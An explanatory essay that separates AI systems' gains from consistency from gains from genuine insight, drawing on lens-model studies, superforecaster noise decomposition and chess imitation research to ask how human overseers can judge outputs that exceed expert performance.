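# Superhuman consistency and superhuman insight: what each means for the oversight of AI

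## What is the difference between making fewer mistakes and understanding more?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform human experts at many tasks, and they can do so either by making fewer mistakes or by understanding more. A program that reads medical scans applies the same procedure to the thousandth scan of the day as to the first, so it flags signs that a tired radiologist knows but overlooks. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis recalled that AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake but that proved decisive.

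The scan reader's advantage is consistency, which means giving the same judgment to the same case every time, without lapses from fatigue, distraction or mood. AlphaGo's move is the best-known candidate for insight, which means knowledge or strategy that the best human experts lack and would not endorse just by looking again carefully. Much of what AI does falls between the two. In deeper search, a system examines far more options than a person could and finds something that experts recognise as right once they see it.

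Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contains a good example of deeper search, though it does not use the term. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify a contract of several thousand pages, but if an AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether the flaw is real. Computer scientists know the same asymmetry from problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a large sudoku.

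One way to classify an answer is to ask whether rested experts with ample time, if shown it, would agree that their own methods lead to it. If they agree and would have found it themselves on a good day, the machine's advantage was consistency. If they agree but could never have worked through enough options to find it, the advantage was deeper search. If they disagree, the answer may be an insight or a mistake, since experts also reject blunders. Their disagreement therefore cannot establish an insight without other evidence of what the right answer was. In Go, the rest of the game provided that evidence when, about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

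The test has to refer to the methods experts had before they saw the answer, because people can come to accept a new idea by studying it, and they learn something in the process.

In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which one language model plays five doctors, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one of its cases, a patient who had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. The language model GPT-5, working without the panel, pursued nerve disorders through a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with the patient's gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and confirmed scurvy. A physician can accept that answer without learning any new medicine,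 so it was not an insight. Whether it counts as consistency or deeper search depends on how many doctors would have thought of scurvy unaided, and reasonable people could draw that line in different places.

### Noise and bias

The distinction builds on an older one, between bias and noise, from the study of human judgment. Bias is systematic error in one direction, and averaging does not remove it. Noise is random error unrelated to the true answer, and averaging independent judgments reduces it. *Noise* illustrates this with two teams shooting at a target. The biased team's shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye. The noisy team's shots land all over the target, but their centre is close to the bullseye.

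The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* with Sibony and Sunstein, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose that appraisers value houses $30,000 too high on average (the bias) and their valuations scatter around that average by $40,000 (the noise). Their root mean square error is then $50,000. Making them perfectly consistent would reduce it only to $30,000, because the bias would remain.

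Noise can be surprisingly large. Kahneman described an insurance company whose executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10% when they priced the same case, but they actually differed by about 55%. Sibony and Sunstein separate three sources of noise. Some judges are generally harsher than others. Judges also differ in which cases they consider serious. And the same judge decides differently when tired, hurried or in a bad mood. They call this third source occasion noise.

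Consistency in the strict sense removes only occasion noise. But when one machine replaces a whole profession, the differences between judges also disappear, because only one judge is left, whether or not it is a good one. Sibony and Sunstein warn that an algorithm based on biased data may reduce noise and still add bias. They also describe algorithms as free of noise, which is true of a fixed formula but not of every AI system. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions.

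### A worked example

Suppose an expert answers yes or no in many cases, using a rule that gives the right answer in 90% of them when applied correctly. In a random 10% of cases, a slip reverses the answer. The expert is right when the rule is right and no slip occurs (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or when the rule is wrong and a slip reverses its answer (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The expert's accuracy is therefore 82%.

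A machine that applies the expert's rule with no slips scores 90%, eight points more than the expert, without using any knowledge the expert lacks. Scoring above 90% requires a better rule.

| Who decides | Rule is right in | Slips in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% of cases | 10% of cases | 82% |
| Machine with the expert's rule | 90% | none | 90% |
| Machine with a perfect rule | 100% | 10% | 90% |
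| Machine with a better rule | 95% | none | 95% |

A machine can thus score 90% by applying the expert's imperfect rule consistently or by applying a perfect rule carelessly. Repeating the cases would show which it is doing. The consistent machine would fail on the same tenth of the cases each time, while the careless one would fail on different cases.

The example assumes that slips are random, but real departures from a rule may not be. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024) calls consistency a key reason why even simple models often outperform trained experts, but adds that some human variation reflects accurate, unspoken knowledge, for instance about unusual cases. In the extreme case, an expert who departed from the rule in exactly the 10% of cases where it was wrong would score 100%, and a machine that removed those departures would score 90%. So anyone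 who credits a machine with removing noise needs some reason to think the departures were noise.

### Superhuman compared with whom?

People often call an AI system superhuman without saying which human they are comparing it with. It could be a typical expert, the best expert, a panel of experts or an expert with unlimited time, and the choice can determine whether the system qualifies. The machine that scores 90% by following the expert's rule beats one expert by eight points. If five such experts slip independently and take a majority vote, they score about 89.3%, which cuts the machine's lead to less than one point. An expert with enough time to catch every slip would match the machine.

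Published comparisons differ in how they calculate human performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which AI systems had overtaken people. On most of the tests the human score came from a majority vote, but on one it was an average of individual scores. Voting removes noise that averaging scores leaves in, so "human performance" had different meanings even within SuperGLUE. Many of the humans were online crowd workers, who earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one of the tests. People also usually answered only a small part of the questions, as little as 3% in one case, while the machines answered all of them.

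Medical studies compare AI with far better-qualified people, but the choice of people still matters. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with physicians in several experiments. One used 79 real emergency-room cases and compared o1 with two attending physicians, who are fully qualified senior doctors. At triage, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the doctors. By the time of admission to hospital, the figures were 79.7%, 75.9% and 68.4%, so o1 led the better doctor by three patients. This is a good result for the model, but it doesn't show that o1 would beat the best doctors or a team. *Science* published the study in 2026 under a title, cited in EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, that no longer contains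 the word "superhuman". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey also pointed out that the task was to write second opinions, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

Microsoft's results for MAI-DxO look more dramatic. According to 凤凰网, the system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors who could look things up correctly diagnosed about 36%. Those doctors were generalists, as Revell (2026) noted in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. A panel of specialists in the relevant diseases would have been harder to beat, and we can't tell from the 47-point gap how well they would have done.

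One way to avoid the ambiguity is to state the comparison outright. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo proposes asking whether a system beats most experts who have a given amount of time for a task, from a second to a year, and then extends the comparison to groups of any size. Under this scheme, a claim that a system is "superhuman" specifies how many experts it beats and how much time they have. More time and more people both help to remove lapses, so a machine is less able to win the harder comparisons by consistency alone. It could still win by searching more deeply, since even a large group can examine only a limited number of options.

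A system can also improve in both ways and still have large gaps. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) studied five language models that are now old. As a group, the models outperformed 85% of individual physicians on written cases. Yet when any one of the models left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. Newer systems are much stronger but still uneven, and one that contributes to new mathematics may lack the steadiness that routine work requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and helped to solve long-standing open problems. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of professional tax work, the same model passed 4.8% of attempts, and the best model passed 10.8%. An attempt passes only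 if it meets 95% of the grading criteria, so a few lapses in a long job are enough to fail it.

### Why the difference matters for oversight

Oversight is everything people do to judge, correct and limit what an AI system does, in training and in use. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as the capacity to monitor, interpret and, when necessary, intervene in the operation of complex systems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) focuses on systems already in use, and notes that overseers are typically experts in the field, who have the background to judge whether an output is accurate. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it,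 and disregard or reverse it.

All of this works best if the overseer can recognise a wrong answer. Where a machine's advantage is consistency, human judgment can serve as the standard if it is careful, because the machine is doing what experts would do at their best. Suppose the expert who is right 82% of the time reviews the machine that follows the same rule and is right 90% of the time. They disagree in one case out of ten, always because the expert has misapplied the rule, and the machine is right in nine out of ten of those disagreements. An expert who overruled the machine every time would bring accuracy back down to 82%. Experts can reduce these mistakes in familiar ways, such as taking more time, asking a second reader, or looking again the next morning.

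When a system's advantage is insight, human judgment isn't automatically the right standard, and more care may not help. A commentator with a veto would have rejected AlphaGo's move. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines a system that detects a cancer no human can see on the scan. If radiologists' readings count as the correct answers, this correct detection lowers the system's score. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, similarly argues that we would not know when machines had passed us on the many tests that use human labels as the truth. Trusting every surprising answer wouldn't solve this, because a blunder can look the same to reviewers as an insight.

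*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a more demanding target. Human feedback on a superhuman system's answer should be as good as if the person understood all of the system's reasons for it and could reflect on the decision without limit. For a missed sign on a scan, an ordinary radiologist with a free hour comes close to meeting that target. For a flaw buried in a contract, the system can show the reviewer what they missed by pointing to the relevant lines. Insight is harder to judge because the reasons may be new to the person judging them. The paper acknowledges that some reasons may be impossible to state briefly in words, for example when they come from statistical patterns in a very large dataset.

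## How can a gain in accuracy be divided between less noise and more knowledge?

Most studies record only one judgment per case, so researchers can't separate lapses from a faulty rule by comparing repeated judgments of the same case. Instead, they infer the split from how the judgments relate to the evidence and to the outcomes. Psychologists have had an equation for this since 1964. It works when the researcher can write down the information that the judge saw, such as a set of test scores. Forecasters of world events draw on whatever they have read, so researchers need a different method for them, and one from 2021 uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. Both methods come from research on people, but the arithmetic is the same for a machine.

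### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as seeing the world through a lens made of cues, which are pieces of information such as test scores or features of a biopsy slide. The cues relate to the judge's estimates on one side and to the true outcomes on the other. A researcher can therefore fit two formulas to the same cues, each of them a weighted sum. One predicts the judge's estimates and the other predicts the outcomes. The lens model equation connects them:

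r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Every letter stands for a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

- r_a is the judge's achievement, the correlation between the judge's estimates and the outcomes.
- R_e measures how predictable the outcomes are. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- R_s measures how closely the judge's estimates follow a weighted sum of the cues. Psychologists usually read it as consistency.
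- G measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones. It is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something valid that a weighted sum misses, such as two symptoms that matter only in combination, or a cue that the researcher did not record.

Because G, R_e and R_s are multiplied together, a judge with perfect weights will still do badly if outcomes are hard to predict or the judge applies the weights erratically.

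The formula fitted to the judge's own estimates is a model of the judge, and the researcher can use it in the judge's place. The model applies its weights exactly, so its R_s is 1, and the term containing C drops out because √(1−1²) is zero. G and R_e stay the same because neither the weights nor the world has changed. The model's validity, meaning its correlation with the outcomes, is therefore G·R_e, which is the validity the judge would have if they applied their own policy without lapses. Compared with the judge, the model gains G·R_e·(1−R_s), where R_s is the judge's value, and loses the C term. Building the model requires no outcomes, so it can't contain knowledge about them that the judge lacked.

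### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried this with the cases of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had completed the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every patient from these scores alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings.

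For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The linear part of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the remaining part is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.05. Their sum is 0.29, which differs from the recorded 0.28 only because the inputs are rounded averages. The accuracy of the model of the judge is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Perfect consistency raised the linear part by 0.07, but the model omits the remaining part, which had added 0.05 to the psychologist's accuracy, and the net gain over the recorded 0.28 was only about 0.03.

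| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correlation with the true diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula | 0.46 |

Better weights improved accuracy about five times as much as steadiness did. The best weighted sum of the same 11 scores reached 0.46, which is 0.15 above the typical model. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44. The psychologists probably would not have found this formula by looking at the scores again more carefully, because they believed that the diagnosis lay in complicated patterns among the scores and that adding them up would work badly. The formula therefore fits the definition of insight better than that of consistency, though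 on a small scale.

The gain from consistency was small but dependable. The models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on in 86% of comparisons, and still in 72% when Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest.

Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling them. The average rating reached an accuracy of 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging cancels lapses and personal quirks but keeps valid knowledge that a weighted sum would drop. R_s rose from 0.77 for the typical psychologist to 0.89 for the average, and C rose from 0.08 to 0.13. The drawback is that all 29 psychologists have to judge every case.

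R_s is an imperfect measure of consistency because a psychologist who followed a complicated rule perfectly would also depart from a weighted sum. Asking people to judge the same case again tests consistency more directly. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' repeated judgments. If a psychologist with that reliability stopped making random errors but kept the same knowledge, their accuracy would rise from 0.28 to 0.28/√0.78, or about 0.32, by the standard correction for random error. Nobody measured the repeatability of Goldberg's psychologists, but this estimate is close to the model's 0.31 and far below 0.46.

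### Novices gain more from steadiness than experts

One diagnostic task can't show how much steadiness improves accuracy in general. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) gathered results from 259 task environments, with almost 320,000 judgments. Mean achievement was 0.55 and the mean validity of the judges' models was 0.64, so the models outperformed the judges by 0.09 on average. Mean R_e was 0.79, so perfect weights would have added about 0.15 more. The gain from steadiness was larger than in Goldberg's study, but again smaller than the gain available from better weights.

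The average combines very different results for novices and experts. Models of novices beat the novices by 0.11, while models of experts beat the experts by only 0.01. The experts' estimates followed a weighted sum about as closely as the novices' did, but their C was much higher, at 0.17 against 0.03, which means that experts were often right when they departed from that sum. Putting the experts' averages into the equation suggests that steadiness alone would have increased accuracy by about 0.09 and that discarding their nonlinear knowledge reduced it by about 0.06. C is thus a rough measure of the accurate, unspoken knowledge that Chignell and colleagues warned of. However, the estimate for experts comes from only 27 environments, and most of the full collection consists of laboratory tasks, many with just two or three cues.

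Kaufmann and colleagues found similar variation in 31 studies in which judges received no feedback. Models beat judges by 0.07 overall, by 0.12 in education and by only 0.01 in medicine, while judges beat models by 0.03 in business. After correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, Kaufmann and colleagues put the overall gain at 0.23, but this compares corrected models (0.62) with uncorrected judges (0.39). Using the corrected figure for judges (0.45) reduces the gain to about 0.17. Even this gain is partly hypothetical, because a formula in real use has to work from imperfect records.

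### Do the judge's own weights matter?

The usual explanation for the success of these models was that they capture an expert's policy without the lapses. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave this explanation in 1971, but a year later he wrote "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972). For each task, an assistant had built 10,000 formulas in which each cue counted in the right direction but had a random weight. On average, these formulas predicted about as well as the models of the judges, and formulas with equal weights did better still. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports the results for five tasks.

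| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
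| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The best-fitting weights look better here than they would in practice, because they were scored on the same cases used to choose them. For the students' grades, such weights scored 0.57 on new cases, slightly below equal weights, because ninety students were too few to estimate ten weights well.

Random weights work because weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. The expert's main contribution is therefore to choose the cues and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes argued that people are good at this and bad at combining the cues. In a study by Einhorn, doctors rated features on the biopsy slides of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then judged overall severity. A formula using the feature ratings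 predicted how long the patients survived. The doctors' overall judgments had almost no correlation with survival, so making them more consistent would not have helped.

Dawes's result shows that a model can beat its judge without having captured anything special about the judge's policy. Steadiness may still matter, because a formula with random weights is perfectly steady too. In Goldberg's data, the random weights had a G of about 0.65 (0.30/0.46), against 0.68 for the psychologists' own weights. Anyone who says that a machine has learned an expert's skill and removed the lapses should therefore also compare it with another steady rule that uses the same cues. The gain from dropping the judge's inconsistency can still be large. In the Illinois results, the model gained 0.17 over the judge, and equal weights added another 0.10.

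### Bias, information and noise

The lens model needs a list of cues, and nobody can list everything that goes into a forecast about a war or an election. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for a list by looking only at how forecasts vary and whether that variation tracks the outcomes. Variation that tracks the outcomes is information, and the rest is noise.

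They illustrate this with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should always say 0.25. Someone who sees the first toss should say 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. These forecasts still average 0.25, and all of their variation comes from information. A forecaster who sees the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0 or 0.6. Those forecasts average 0.3, which is too high, so this forecaster is biased.

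Forecasts become noisy when a forecaster sees the first toss and an unrelated one but believes both count. This forecaster says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The forecasts still average 0.25, but their variance is now 0.1875, and their covariance with the outcome (the variation they share with it) is only 0.0625. Information is therefore 0.0625, and noise is the remaining 0.125.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Always forecasting 0.25 scores 0.1875. From there, the score falls by the amount of information and rises by the amount of noise and by the square of the bias. The forecaster who saw only the first toss scores 0.1875 − 0.0625, or 0.125. The forecaster who had the same information but was misled by the unrelated toss scores 0.25, which is worse than knowing nothing.

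This simple sum has a flaw, which is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so bias and noise get mixed up. Even the forecaster whose only fault is to overrate heads has 0.015 of noise by this calculation. Satopää and colleagues therefore work on an unbounded scale. They imagine that all the forces for and against an event add up to a number Z*, and that the event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of Z*, called Z. The parts of the model are then:

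- Bias: μ = E[Z] − E[Z*], the average gap between the reading and the truth.
- Information: γ = Cov(Z, Z*), which runs from 0 for no information to 1 for complete information.
- Noise: δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*), the variation in the reading that has nothing to do with Z*.
- Forecast: p = Φ(Z/√(1−γ)), where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve.

Z* has a variance of 1, so 1−γ is the part of the truth that the forecaster can't see. The smaller this part is, the closer the forecasts get to 0 or 1.

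### What made superforecasters better

The forecasts analysed with the model came from a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. A typical question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. At the end of each year, the organisers named the most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters and let them work together the following year. Thirty days before the answer was known, the average Brier score on 140 questions was 0.19 for untrained individuals and 0.08 for superforecasters.

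| Component | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Reduction in the starting Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (μ) | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information (γ) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise (δ) | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

Less noise accounts for half of the total reduction, less bias for about a third, and more information for the remaining sixth. The untrained forecasters' bias was to expect change too often. Tetlock and Mellers, two of the paper's authors, had earlier presented superforecasters as people who pick up subtle clues that others miss, but the new analysis led them to put more weight on discipline.

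A tutorial on probability also reduced noise, though nobody had planned for it to. It was partly meant to correct biases such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates, but less noise improved individuals' scores by 6.2%, less bias by only 0.8%, and added information not at all.

Averaging forecasts has a similar effect. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging untrained individuals' probabilities improved their Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 because the averages were too close to 0.5 and lost some information. Averaging smooths out every disagreement as if it were noise, so it dilutes knowledge that only one well-informed person has.

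### How far to trust the split

The share credited to each component depends partly on a convention. Suppose one forecaster has no information and so much noise that every forecast is a random 0 or 1, for a Brier score of 0.5, while another is perfect and scores 0. If the noisy forecaster first gets full information, the score doesn't change because the forecasts are still random, so removing the noise then gets credit for the whole 0.5. In the other order, removing the noise improves the score to 0.25, and information gets credit for the remaining 0.25. Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, which here gives noise reduction three quarters of the credit and information one quarter. This is a fair way to divide a joint effect, but it helps to explain how the superforecasters' information could nearly double and still get only 8.1% of the credit.

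Noise in this model also includes much more than lapses. The forecaster misled by the unrelated coin toss would give the same answer every time the same two tosses came up, and so is perfectly consistent and lacks only the knowledge of which tosses count. Superforecasters may likewise have less noise partly because they know which news to ignore. So the 23.5% doesn't measure consistency as defined earlier, and some of it may come from knowledge.

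The model can separate noise from missing information only by assuming that forecasters are unaware of their own noise and bias. A forecaster who knew that a reading was noisy might shift each forecast towards the base rate. If the correction were perfect, the forecasts would look exactly like those of a noise-free person with less information, where the amount of information is γ²/(γ+δ). With the estimates for untrained individuals, that amount would be about 0.08 instead of 0.32. The same error would therefore count as noise or as missing information depending on whether the forecaster had corrected for it.

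The paper warns that the noise term could absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out, and that a better fit for one group could look like less noise in that group. The model shows some sign of a poor fit. With the published estimates, it gives Brier scores of about 0.25 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, while the tournament recorded 0.19 and 0.08. It reproduces the gap between the groups well but makes both look less accurate than they were. The percentages in the table are relative to the model's starting score of about 0.25, not the recorded 0.19.

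Two other checks gave better results. The model assumes that the hidden readings follow a normal distribution and that questions are independent of each other. In simulations that moderately broke these assumptions, it still recovered the true values reasonably well. In a pilot experiment, people predicted the moves of programmed players in a repeated game. The researchers separately varied the information, noise and bias in what people saw, and the model detected each change. But in simplified versions tested on tournament data, letting information differ between the groups barely improved the predictions. The evidence for the information part of the split is therefore weaker than the evidence for noise and bias.

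The lens model is also sensitive to technical choices. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and found that 77% of the officers beat the models of their own judgments. Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and refitted the models. Dawes reports that 72% of the models then beat the officers. The officers' judgments were the same in both analyses, so their apparent valid knowledge was at least partly a result of poor scaling in the first models.

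Repeated judgments would remove some of this uncertainty. They are hard to collect from people, who remember their earlier answers, but easy to collect from language models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the same three-way split to these models.

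## Can a system trained on fallible people outperform all of them?

A system that only imitates people can outperform every one of them if they make different mistakes. Each of Goldberg's formulas copied one psychologist and usually did slightly better than that psychologist by leaving out the lapses. A language model copies many people at once, so it can also leave out mistakes that only some of them make. To correct the mistakes that most of them share, it needs something besides imitation, such as learning from results.

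### How imitation becomes a vote

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. If 60% of the people who answer a question in the training text say A and 40% say B, a perfect imitator gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. If it then answers by drawing at random from these probabilities, it does as well on average as a person picked at random from the crowd, so its average score can't exceed the best member's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Transcendence* for the case where every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

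A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the usual method, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the 60% and 40% unchanged, while a temperature of 0.2 turns them into 88% and 12%. Near zero, the model almost always answers A, the crowd's most common answer, which would win a vote.

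Voting can do much better than the average voter. Suppose that five advisers answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259.
- All five are right with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078.

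These add up to 0.683, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such advisers it would be right about 98% of the time.

Voting cannot correct a shared error, which is a mistake that several judges or models make on the same cases. If five advisers are each right 60% of the time and are always right and wrong together, their majority is also right 60% of the time. If most people hold a false belief about 20% of the questions, a large enough vote gets those questions wrong, and adding voters cannot raise its accuracy above 80%. Voting can even reduce accuracy. When five independent advisers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time. Therefore, if most people make a mistake, a model sampled at a low temperature makes it every time.

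### Stronger than the chess players it copied

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with chess. They trained three small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on games from the website Lichess. The first model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next move from the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a view of the board or any information about which moves were good.

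The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

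To find out where the gain came from, the researchers took positions from the 1000 model's games and had Stockfish evaluate the moves the model would choose at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's best move | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

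The average gain of about two percentage points came mostly from a few positions where the low temperature helped a lot. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move avoids the blunders. The model became more consistent, but it still missed Stockfish's best move about 70% of the time.

Most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so this wasn't a literal vote. The model had to pool the habits of players who had never faced the same board by treating similar positions alike. Even removing noise can therefore require some generalisation.

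The researchers think that the 1500 model failed because its data were not diverse enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who does. In common positions, players' moves did vary less in the 1300 dataset than in the 1000 dataset, and less still in the 1500 dataset. This fits the explanation, but three models are not many, and a small network that plays without seeing the board may have reached its own limit near 1500. The researchers also stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

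### Denoising, selecting and generalising

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, distinguishes three ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. The researchers tested all three with a network of facts about invented people and places, which no existing model could know. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts. The researchers then trained language models on the paragraphs and checked how many of the true facts the models could complete.

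**Denoising** is the vote described above, and it requires the experts' errors to be independent. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model still got more than 80% right at low temperature, because about 20 experts gave the right answer to a typical question while the other 80 split their votes among many wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single expert.

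**Selection** means relying on the right expert for each question. Imagine a lawyer who is always right about law and guesses at yes-or-no questions about medicine, and a doctor who does the reverse. On a test that covers both subjects equally, each scores 75% on average. If lawyers write 90% of the text on legal questions and doctors write 90% of the text on medical ones, a model that imitates this text scores 95% on average, even at a temperature of 1. The model would still usually answer correctly if all the doctors shared a misconception about law, because lawyers write most of the text on that subject.

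The condition is that people write more about what they know, so that the better of two experts on a question tends to be the one who answers it more often. For experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues express this as E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0, where r is an expert's expected score on a question, g is the share of the answers to it that come from that expert, and E is the average over all questions. In the experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. But these experts mostly kept to their own subjects, which people on the internet don't always do, and accuracy fell as the experts strayed from them.

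**Generalisation** means answering a question that none of the experts could answer. One expert may know which town a woman was born in, and another may know which country the town is in, while neither knows her country of birth. The researchers trained a model on such single facts and on examples of combining two facts from the same expert's field, then asked it to combine facts from different fields. It got 34% right, against 20% for a simple method that guesses based on which names occur together. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60%, because the task then becomes two questions, each of which some expert could answer. The model had learned nearly all the single facts but had difficulty combining them. It improved steadily with more examples of how to combine facts, but experts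 can supply only a limited number.

Denoising improves consistency, in the broad sense that includes removing differences between judges. Selection adds a breadth of expertise that no individual has, but a panel with a specialist for each subject would have it too. Generalisation comes closest to insight because it produces answers that nobody in the training data had. In this experiment, though, anyone who saw the two linking facts would accept the answer at once, so "deeper search" is a better description. The paper states that its framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

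### Learning from results instead of from people

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries something, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The quality of human answers doesn't limit the system, because the score depends on whether the attempt worked, not on whether a person would have made it. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned entirely from games against itself.

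Language models can't easily start from nothing in this way. There are so many possible texts that a model writing at random would almost never earn a reward, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Developers therefore first train a model to imitate text and then apply RL to problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and code. Researchers disagree about whether this second stage teaches the model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

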